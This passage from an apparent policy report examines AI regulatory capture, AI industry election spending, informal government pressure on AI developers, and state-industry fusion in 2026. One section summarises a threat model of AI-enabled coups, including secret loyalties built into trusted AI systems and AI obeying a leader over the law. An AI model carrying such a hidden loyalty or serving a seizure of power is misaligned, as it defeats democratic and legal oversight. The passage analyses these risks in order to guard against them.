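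*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' own safety work can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. SB 53 partly fits this description, but it makes the companies' frameworks binding, which the companies could not have done by themselves.

Evidence from other industries is firmer. Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on proposed federal rules with the agencies' final decisions. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit businesses but not other groups. New York's new AI office, which can write binding rules, may face the same imbalance if only developers can afford to send it detailed comments.

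A company's help with legislation can extend to drafting a whole bill, as when Anthropic's staff gave congressional offices a complete text. Publicity is a defence against this kind of influence that takes few resources. In this case it led Anthropic to promise changes, but it depended on a leak.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

American companies and their owners can also try to influence who gets elected. A *super PAC* is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress by election day. About $50 million of it was meant to help Democrats.

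Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* list each network's donors and the candidates it spent most on. Both networks also include non-profits that don't have to name their donors, which helps explain the larger fundraising totals in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending figure for Public First combines its Democratic and Republican arms, which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) count separately.

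| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million; other Anthropic staff, about $2 million |
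| Money it says it raised | More than $140 million by April | $80 million by June |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stipulated that its gifts to Public First's non-profit cannot pay for election campaigns. That condition matters less than it seems, because the non-profit can spend Anthropic's money on other work, which frees other donors' money for elections. The non-profit is the largest donor to both of the network's party arms.

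Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta was also funding super PACs in Texas and California. Innovation Council Action, a group aligned with the White House's AI agenda, pledged $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation (2026).

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. AI campaigners, including other pro-safety groups, spent $27 million on the race, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but neither network had backed the winner, Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you". Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

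Both networks had good records in other primaries. By the middle of the year, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, and Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But White explains that campaign groups often support near-certain winners to buy loyalty and improve their win rates.

Close races in the general election were a better test. Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Public First had more success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. But a Republican it had supported with $960,000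 in an Alabama primary lost in November, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that safety groups "won big" but thinks AI did not decide most people's votes. Democrats won almost everywhere, so the results are weak evidence about what either side's money achieved.

A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.2 million against Bores might quietly drop their own bill, an effect that would not show up in election results. That threat is weaker now. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected, and that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. It still has about $20 million for future campaigns.

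### What the companies have pushed for

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the leaders of all the major AI companies called for urgent federal legislation in September 2026. Stigler's theory could explain this as an attempt by established companies to protect themselves. It less easily explains why OpenAI's president had helped pay for a campaign against strict regulation, since costly rules would protect OpenAI. Andreessen and Horowitz fit the theory better because their firm invests in start-ups, which compliance costs would hurt more, although the firm has also invested in OpenAI.

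Anthropic's critics say that its policies would benefit its business. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, would do little to hold back small rivals, because it exempts them from most of its duties. Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence for the critics, because it would have made it hard for the government to block any frontier developer's model. So far, leading companies have had more success in keeping rules mild than in using them to shut out competitors. This pattern is closer to what the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared.

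Callander sees a possible benefit when an industry is divided. If AI companies lobby against one another, no single group can overwhelm the legislature, and each company has a reason to reveal what it knows about the technology. Officials can then compare OpenAI's account of a risk with Anthropic's.

This helps less where the companies agree, and they nearly agree on pre-emption. OpenAI's blueprint and Leading the Future both call for federal law to override state laws. In February, Anthropic praised Public First's non-profit for opposing attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to KERA News (2026). But Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden some state laws in return for federal safeguards that many safety advocates considered weak.

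### Better design, or no regulator at all?

Opponents can argue that Congress should not create a regulator that companies are likely to capture. Supporters reply that the danger is a reason to design the regulator better. Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree, rejecting the older view that powerful companies inevitably take over their regulators and destroy any public benefit.

Suppose unregulated AI would cause $10 billion of expected harm a year. An honest regulator would prevent $6 billion of it, and a partly captured one would prevent $2 billion. Capture costs the public $4 billion, but the public is still $2 billion better off than with no regulator. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*, and the sensible response is to repair the agency. Now suppose the captured regulator also keeps out a new company whose products would have been worth $3 billion to the public.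 The public is then $1 billion worse off than with no regulator. This is *strong capture*, and Congress should abolish or replace the agency.

Without a regulator, companies would have no agency to capture, but they would keep the power to decide what risks everyone else must bear. They could also still lobby the state for favours, such as immunity from lawsuits. Leading the Future's main goal, for example, is a federal law that overrides state laws. Carpenter uses the term *corrosive capture* for cases in which an industry weakens the rules that restrain it, so weak or missing rules can themselves be a result of capture.

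Waiting to regulate is also risky. Callander describes a race in which officials need time to learn how to regulate AI, while the industry uses that time to gain political power. By the time officials know what to do, companies may be able to stop them. He suggests creating a dedicated agency early, or giving an existing one clear authority before companies can seek out the agency friendliest to them.

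The 2026 midterms suggest that the industry has not yet won the fight over regulation. Callander lists four sources of political power: the number of votes a group can deliver, public sympathy, money, and having voters in the right places. AI companies had plenty of money in 2026 but little sympathy. That could change as more people depend on their products. If a regulator tried to withdraw a model that 100 million Americans used at work, opposition from those users might protect the company without any spending by a super PAC.

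Congress can do more about some kinds of influence than others. Revenue thresholds and gradual duties protect smaller companies. Regulators rely on companies' expertise mostly because they lack money and staff. AI super PACs spent nearly eight times as much on the midterms as CAISI, the federal testing body, receives in a year. A larger budget would let CAISI hire more experts and check companies' claims itself. Officials could also publish every draft companies send them. Election spending is harder to limit because the Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech.

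Congress can also limit the damage from capture by not relying on one agency. If companies captured a federal regulator, state attorneys general could still enforce state laws, and injured people could still sue. A federal law that blocked both would give companies much more to gain from capturing the regulator.

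## Jawboning: pressure on AI companies outside the law

Officials often put pressure on AI companies without passing a law or issuing an order. *Jawboning* is informal pressure by officials on a private company, backed by powers they hold for other purposes. For example, a White House aide might phone an AI company and ask it to delay a new model while another department is deciding whether to renew the company's contracts. The company would have no order to challenge in court.

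Officials can jawbone AI companies without any AI law, so leaving AI unregulated does not keep the government out of companies' decisions. But a new regulator would have powers of its own, and its officials could hint at using them. Whether formal rules would make jawboning better or worse depends largely on why companies give in to it.

### Persuasion and coercion

Critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning in 1962, when he threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. Today the word mostly refers to pressure on companies that carry other people's speech, such as broadcasters and social media platforms, according to Genevieve Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026).

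In testimony to a Senate committee, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2025) distinguished two meanings of "jawboning". An official may persuade a company with good reasons, helped by the authority of the office, or coerce it by hinting at retaliation. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because a polite request may imply a threat.

Two New York cases show how judges have distinguished persuasion from threats. In 1980 a city welfare official asked department stores not to sell a board game about welfare, which he thought unfair to taxpayers and welfare recipients. A federal appeals court saw this as sincere persuasion. Later, Staten Island's borough president wrote to a billboard company about an anti-gay message. His letter mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company got from its billboards there and asked the company to contact his legal counsel. The same court ruled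 in 2003 that a jury could find the letter threatening, even though he did not regulate billboards.

Volokh points out that the welfare official had no enforcement power over the stores, and asks how the case might have differed if the official had been a sheriff. He compares regulated companies to employees, who may take a boss's remark as a warning when a stranger would ignore it.

### The Supreme Court's rule

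*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of titles it considered objectionable for young readers. The commission could not ban a book, but it could recommend that the state prosecute a shop. Although booksellers could keep selling the books and defend themselves in court, the Supreme Court found that the commission had created an informal system of censorship, which the First Amendment forbids.

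The Court considered jawboning again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook its unrelated violations if it stopped selling policies branded by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. She also sent banks and insurers letters about the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

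All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Vullo could punish real breaches of insurance law, but not in order to silence the NRA. The justices treated an offer of leniency like a threat, and held that an official can violate the Constitution even if the company ignores the pressure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that "a government official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". The case is a warning for AI regulation because New York is putting its new AI office in the department that Vullo ran.

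### Why the plaintiffs in Murthy lost

*Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, shows how hard it can be to use this rule. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals alleged that the Biden administration had pressed social media platforms to remove posts about subjects such as COVID-19 vaccines and lockdowns. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three because they lacked *standing*, the right to bring a particular case. To have standing, plaintiffs must show that the defendant caused them an injury a court can remedy.

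None of the plaintiffs could show that official pressure had led to the removal of their own posts. Because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, it was not enough to show that the pressure had made removals more likely. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, but they had too little evidence that the pressure was continuing, and the platforms could keep enforcing the same policies even if officials stopped. The Court therefore did not decide whether the administration had coerced anyone.

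A chatbot user would face the same problem. If a model stopped discussing a subject after an official phoned its developer, the user would probably not know about the call, and the developer could say it had planned the change anyway. Lakier explains that a company under direct pressure could sue much more easily because it would not have to prove that the pressure worked. But such companies rarely sue, because they will need officials' goodwill again. In *Vullo*, the NRA sued but the insurers did not.

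### When informal pressure is legitimate

Lakier gives the most useful account of what officials may still do. They can criticise a company harshly, warn it about a danger, explain the law and ask it to change course. They may not attach a penalty to refusal or a reward to compliance with the intent of making the company obey. A small or vague penalty still counts, even if the official conveys it gently. Judges should therefore consider the official's powers and the setting as well as the words.

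Lakier's hardest case involves a threat of bad publicity. An Illinois sheriff wanted credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. His staff warned the companies that he would hold a press conference about their ties to sex trafficking unless they complied. Lakier thinks he was free to hold the press conference but not to use it as a threat. If he had spoken publicly, the companies and Backpage could have answered him, but because the private threat worked, he never had to defend his claims.

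Officials can make their intentions clearer by giving their reasons, citing the relevant law and stating what they have no power to do. For example, an official at CAISI, the federal AI testing body, could show a developer that its filter fails, ask it to delay the model's release, and say that refusing would have no consequences. But if the official also mentioned the company's pending contract with another agency, the developer could reasonably take the request as a threat.

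Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, doubts that anyone can separate persuasion from coercion so neatly. He calls the line American courts draw "somewhat fictitious" because officials' words always have the state's power behind them. Courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated threats of regulation as a legal problem. He is right that a request from a regulator is never quite like one from a stranger. Lakier's test can still work because it depends on whether the official tied a consequence to the answer, though it is hard to prove what an official said in a private call.

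The First Amendment protects speech but not business decisions in general, so it gave little help to the steel companies Kennedy pressed over their prices. A chatbot's opinion of a president looks much more like speech than does a company's decision about which customers may use a model that can break into computers. AI companies may therefore have the weakest legal protection when officials press them about catastrophic risk, which is also where some pressure is easiest to justify.

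### When a company gives in

A company that cares mainly about money will give in when:

cost of yielding < chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation

Suppose an official asks an AI company to drop a feature, which would cost it $50 million. The company thinks that refusing carries a 2% chance of losing $5 billion through cancelled contracts, fines or delays:

2% × $5 billion = $100 million

Yielding costs half as much as the expected retaliation, so the company yields, even though officials would probably have done nothing. Now suppose that courts would quickly block most acts of retaliation, which cuts the chance to 0.5%:

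0.5% × $5 billion = $25 million

The company now refuses. The break-even point is a 1% chance, so a modest improvement in legal protection can change the decision.

The history of jawboning fits this pattern fairly well. Steel companies had a lot to lose from low prices, and they raised prices again less than a year after Kennedy's threats. Radio stations would lose almost nothing by replacing a few songs, but they could not operate without a licence from the Federal Communications Commission. They gave in far more easily in 1971, when the commission sent them a list of 22 songs with "drug-oriented" lyrics. Stations across the country stopped playing the songs, and some dropped every record by certain artists.

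The chance in the formula is the extra risk of punishment from refusing. If the company expects a 1.2% chance of punishment even after it yields, refusing adds only 0.8 percentage points, or $40 million of expected loss, so it should refuse. Threats therefore work better when officials are known for leaving obedient companies alone.

A company also counts only its own costs, so it would give up the feature to avoid an expected loss of $100 million even if the feature was worth $500 million to the public. Some companies act before officials ask. Álvarez Ugarte cites research on "anticipatory obedience", in which platforms adopt the policies they think officials want, so that nobody has to pass a law.

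### The Missouri letters

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Bailey suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice under state law. He also demanded documents on how the companies suppress or rank information, a request broad enough to cover almost everything about how they train their models.

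Bailey's state had brought *Murthy* to stop federal officials from doing something very similar. Lakier told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change what chatbots say about the president. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous".

The companies would probably have won in court, but none of them publicly defended its chatbot's right to answer. Douek explained that "the formal rule" matters little if companies have political incentives to appease officials. Those incentives can be strong. If changing one answer cost a company $100,000, the change would be worthwhile if it avoided a more than 0.002% chance of losing $5 billion. Officials can also use a company's documents against it later, and an embarrassing email may do more damage than the lawsuit.

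### The White House and Mythos

Pressure over political opinions is easy to condemn, but the White House's intervention over Mythos in April 2026 is harder to judge because Mythos posed a real danger. It could find and exploit flaws in critical software on its own. When Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more organisations access, on top of the original 50 or so, the White House told the company it objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

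Officials gave two reasons. They worried that more users would mean more misuse, which was plausible, since a small group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for government users, including the National Security Agency. In giving the second reason, the government was acting as a customer, putting its own access ahead of that of companies that wanted to find flaws in their own systems.

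Anthropic accepted the refusal. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it unclear whether the White House had any legal authority to refuse, but agreed that the company would have been unwise to test it. No public account describes an explicit threat. Officials hardly needed one, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. At the same time, the White House was drafting an order that would let other agencies work around the designation. Anthropic therefore had reason to fear further penalties and to hope for relief, and under *Vullo* either can be a means of coercion.

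Mowshowitz also reports that Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who generally opposes heavy AI regulation, thinks informal, arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal ones because they favour well-connected companies. In this case, European firms wanted access to Mythos but had no procedure for requesting it. They could not know whether officials had refused them for security reasons or because of an unrelated quarrel with Europe.

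### Voluntary tests and export controls

In May 2026, the Trump administration delayed its executive order on voluntary testing because Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The 2 June version was slimmer and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Axios' *Scoop* reports that David Sacks, who was advising the White House, had secured the licensing provision to avoid regulatory capture by the largest companies.

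A formally voluntary test can still be hard to refuse. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the government could achieve much of what a testing law would by making cooperation a condition of federal business. Another commentator answered that losing this business had not forced Anthropic to obey. Tillipman replied that the other companies had accepted the government's terms. By then Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing testing agreements with CAISI.

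The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 soon followed. An official told Axios that the alarm began when another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause its latest models. After Anthropic refused, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls in a letter to Amodei on 12 June. Anthropic cut off all its customers that night to be sure of complying, and called the matter "a misunderstanding".

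The jawboning was the request that came before Lutnick's letter. The letter itself was a formal legal act, and it showed what could happen to a company that refused. Critics told Axios that the controls amounted to licensing, ten days after the president had ruled licensing out. The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

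The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began to regain access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a *classifier*, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, to block attempts to exploit the models.

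The pressure may have made the models safer. If the jailbreak was serious, officials were right to ask for a pause, and a better safeguard justified 18 days of lost access. But outsiders cannot tell whether the models had failed any standard or what the new classifier had to achieve.

Other developers also learned from the episode. Punishing one company can make officials' requests to every other company more persuasive, because it raises those companies' estimates of the chance of retaliation. Suppose a rival with $5 billion at stake put that chance at 0.5% before June and 5% afterwards. The most it would spend to comply with a demand would rise from $25 million to $250 million.

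### Would a regulator have more leverage?

Opponents of regulation can argue that a new agency would give officials more power to threaten companies. Vullo could put pressure on insurers because her department regulated them, and the FCC could frighten radio stations because it controlled their licences. David Bazelon, a judge who heard many appeals against the FCC, blamed the agency's wide, largely unchecked discretion. Tuccille concludes in *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* that the best remedy is to take coercive power away from the government. An official who could suspend a model for 90 days, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, might ask its developer for a more flattering chatbot without mentioning that power.

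Supporters of regulation can reply that officials already have leverage through consumer protection law, federal contracts and export controls. A statute with a narrow purpose and quick court review could make threats less believable, because a developer would know an agency could not lawfully suspend its model over a political answer.

Both arguments can be right, because a company fears all of an official's powers together. In the earlier example, the existing powers created an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose Congress creates an agency that can delay a model at a cost of $4 billion, under rules so strict that refusing an improper request carries only a 0.5% chance of delay. That adds $20 million to the expected loss. If the existing powers stay the same, the total rises to $120 million, and officials have more leverage.

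But suppose the same statute also restricts the use of the old powers against AI companies, cutting the chance of retaliation through them from 2% to 0.5%. Their expected cost falls to $25 million and the total to $45 million, so the company can now refuse the $50 million demand. A regulator with clear rules therefore reduces jawboning only if the law also limits the powers that officials already use. Anthropic's draft bill did not meet this condition because it did not limit export controls.

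But stronger protection for companies would also let them refuse good requests. Informal pressure is fast, and some scholars, including Tim Wu, have defended it for industries that change too quickly for detailed rules. If officials had discovered a real flaw in Mythos, a phone call might have gotten it fixed within hours. Officials could keep much of this speed if a statute let them follow a refused request with a short emergency order, subject to court review. This process would have been a better way to handle the events of June.

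### The JAWBONE Act

Congress is considering a bill against jawboning. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act, or JAWBONE Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) links the bill to Republican objections to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies and Democratic objections to the Trump administration's threats against broadcasters over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel.

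The bill would bar federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, broadcasters, online platforms and providers of AI systems into adding, changing or removing content. As Calvert (2026) explains in *The JAWBONE Act*, victims could sue for damages and court orders even if the pressure failed. People can already seek damages from state officials who violate their First Amendment rights, but have no equivalent general right against federal officials. Damages would also help with one of the problems in *Murthy*, because a plaintiff seeking damages for past harm does not have to prove that the pressure will continue.

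The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). That is its latest reported step. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, worried about the bill's effect on AI safety. The bill exempts communications that are part of an investigation or enforcement under federal law, but no federal law sets safety standards for AI models. She thought that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, the request might be illegal and the company could sue the employee. Cruz disagreed but promised to work with her on how the bill treats AI.

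A simple request about uranium should be lawful, because the bill forbids only coercion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) stresses that officials must stay free to share information and respond to emergencies. Still, courts judge coercion by context, so a cautious official might say nothing for fear of a lawsuit. A federal AI safety law would reduce this problem by giving officials a clear legal basis for some requests.

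The bill would also not cover much of the pressure that AI companies have faced. It applies only to federal officials, so it would not have stopped Bailey's letters. A demand that Anthropic add a filter to Fable might count as pressure to change content, since a filter changes the model's output, but a demand that the company serve 50 customers instead of 120 probably would not.

### Publishing official contacts

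Another approach is to make officials disclose their contacts with companies. The JAWBONE Act would require agencies to log summaries of certain communications and put them on a public website. Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the website and the bill's references to AI providers, but the committee rejected it 15 to 13. A 2023 Republican bill would have made federal officials report to Congress some of their contacts with social media companies, but it did not become law.

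Álvarez Ugarte favours disclosure because it would expose abuses without stopping regulators from talking to companies. A public log might also have given the plaintiffs in *Murthy* some of the evidence they lacked. Lakier would consider requiring companies to report these contacts too. If both sides had to log the same call, the company's record could expose an official who left it out.

For frontier AI, publishing log entries immediately could be dangerous. If a log showed that officials had asked a company to fix a particular flaw, attackers would know where to look. Congress could receive the full entry at once, and the public could receive a summary after the company had fixed the flaw. A log also cannot record anticipatory obedience, because officials make no request when a company guesses what they want and does it. Reducing this influence requires narrowing officials' powers, so that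 companies have less reason to guess.

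## State–industry fusion: when the check and the checked merge

When a company gives in to official pressure, both the company and the officials may later profit from the relationship. *State–industry fusion* occurs when government and company interests, money or personnel merge so that neither side is able or willing to check the other. Some opponents of AI regulation expect it to end in this kind of partnership between regulators and companies.

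### Fusion, capture and state control

Under state–industry fusion, the government and AI companies each gain from the other's power, so neither wants to restrain it. This differs from regulatory capture, where companies steer the regulator, and from state control, where officials steer the companies.

Capture, state control and fusion could each lead to the release of the model that can guide an attacker into an electricity grid. A captured agency allows the release because the company has persuaded officials that the filter is good enough. Under state control, the company wants to wait, but officials force a release because the army needs the model. Under fusion, the company wants the revenue and the officials want the military advantage and a rising stock market, so both agree to release it. Neither has to persuade or threaten the other, so there may be no angry memo or lawsuit to alert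 the public.

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating governments and AI companies as natural opponents. They classify interactions between the two by which side acts and whether the action increases or reduces the other's power.

| Who acts | Effect | Examples from Singh and Reuel |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Weakens the state | Moving to a country with laxer rules, or keeping a model's design secret |
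| State | Weakens companies | Fines, antitrust cases, export controls and compulsory safety tests |
| Company | Strengthens the state | Surveillance systems, weapons, propaganda and economic growth |
| State | Strengthens companies | Subsidies, legal loopholes, and priority access to chips and energy |

Fusion here means that the state and the companies strengthen each other, and the state stops doing anything that weakens the companies. Singh and Reuel's American example tends toward this. In January 2025 President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure by 2029. Google and OpenAI also asked his administration to relax copyright limits on training data.

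Singh and Reuel's framework records who gains but not whether anyone had a choice. It counts the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a company that strengthens the state, partly because its models censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. But Chinese law requires such censorship, so DeepSeek's compliance could reflect state control rather than fusion. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their account leaves out intentions and has no way to measure changes in power.

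### The objection in steps

The argument that regulation leads to fusion has four steps:

1. Officials cannot judge a frontier model without seeing company secrets and talking to its developers regularly.
2. Close contact gives both sides shared interests. Officials get early access to powerful tools and perhaps a future job, while companies get contracts and protection from rivals.
3. Each side then has less reason to restrain the other.
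4. The public ends up facing a single bloc that controls both the law and the most capable AI.

The second step is the weakest. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic for about two years, and the relationship ended in court. Contact creates shared interests mainly when the two sides have something to trade. An office that only tests models has little to offer a company, but a department can offer a great deal if it also buys models, controls exports and owns shares.

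### Andreessen's account

Marc Andreessen, the investor who later helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, claims that officials once planned such a bloc. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, a December 2024 podcast episode, he recalled members of the Biden administration telling him in meetings that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. He also said they told him not to fund AI start-ups.

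Sam Altman denied this on the same podcast later that month. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying "I don't think it's true". Altman had attended meetings with officials and other AI companies, but he said he had never heard "anything like that". He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to arrange it.

Both men had an interest in the matter. OpenAI would presumably have been one of the protected companies, while Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and he had argued against AI regulation since 2023. The administration's public position was the opposite of the one Andreessen described. After a January 2024 meeting on AI and competition, the White House (2024) said it was committed to promoting competition and applying antitrust law to new industries, though this does not show what officials said in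 private.

Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, made a milder version of the claim in July 2024. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him complaining that Biden's advisers thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". This is a fairly good prediction about cost. Andreessen may have heard the same prediction from officials and mistaken it for a plan. But if officials deal only with the companies they expect to survive, they can help make the prediction come true.

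### Why a single bloc would be dangerous

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the worst outcome, a coup carried out with AI. Anyone who seizes a country today needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. A leader might deploy AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law requires. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that other people trust, or a few people might keep AI's most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and military planning, to themselves.

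Each of these is harder when developers and the government are separate. A president who wanted a personally loyal army of machines would need a developer to build it, and the developer could refuse and warn Congress. A chief executive who hid a loyalty in military software would have to get it past the government's testers. If the two merged, the developer might not want to refuse the president's request, and the testers might not want to look for a hidden loyalty.

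This scenario concerns future AI, and close ties between officials and companies are not evidence that anyone is planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues think a company's own leaders could also seize power, so the scenario doesn't favour leaving the companies alone. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want stronger oversight of frontier developers by both the legislature and the executive, so they see some official contact with the companies as part of the protection against a coup.

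### Contracts

Military contracts are the most visible tie, but the sums are small for the companies. The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year:

$100 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.15% of revenue

Losing the contract itself would hardly hurt the companies, and the government may need them more than they need its money. In April 2026 Axios reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

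OpenAI and Google have agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "all lawful purposes" in classified settings. Both claim that their deals still respect the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted. Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts expert, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the terms, because those terms become the administration's policy in practice (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). The agency and the company can settle such a policy between themselves, with no vote or public hearing.

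### Shares

Shares create a stronger common interest, because the government gains whenever the company does. In August 2025, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Biden administration had promised Intel up to $11 billion in grants, but the Trump administration froze most of the money. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that Trump then publicly called for Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to step down because of his links with China. Tan defended himself at a White House meeting, and about a week later a Commerce Department lawyer offered to release $8.9 billion in return for roughly a tenth of the company.

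*USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board papers in which the lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that rejection "will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The directors found the terms unattractive but accepted them within days. Intel's lawyers now argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, and the Justice Department argues that the law on chip subsidies allows the deal.

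This began as jawboning, but both sides have since done well. The government paid $20.47 a share. By late November 2026 the price was $57.40:

433 million shares × $57.40 ≈ $24.9 billion

A decision that cut Intel's share price by 10% would now cost the government about $2.5 billion on paper and embarrass the president, who regularly praises the investment. The government shares in Intel's success but has little power to question its managers, because it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

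A government stake in a frontier developer would create a more direct conflict of interest than one in Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that possibility in June. A 10% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $175 billion at the end of the company's first day on the stock market. If a safety order delayed a model and reduced the company's value by 4%, the government's stake would lose $7 billion in value, about 700 times CAISI's annual budget.

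A government stake would give the public a share of the profits from a technology that may put many people out of work, and a government that has to deal with any catastrophe has good reason to avoid one. But the loss from a delay would be immediate and visible, while the catastrophe might never happen.

### People

David Sacks, an investor, and Sriram Krishnan, who used to work at Andreessen's firm, produced the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Andreessen himself now advises the president as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*). According to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, his firm has invested in more than 142 AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and he sits on Meta's board.

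The man who warned about a few companies working closely with the government now advises it while holding stakes in two of those companies. An investor in 142 companies has a strong reason to favour light rules for them all, though he has less reason to favour one of them than its chief executive would. A president also needs advisers who understand the industry. Techdirt argues that investors like Andreessen backed Trump to gain access and power. They did gain access, but this alone doesn't show that it was their motive.

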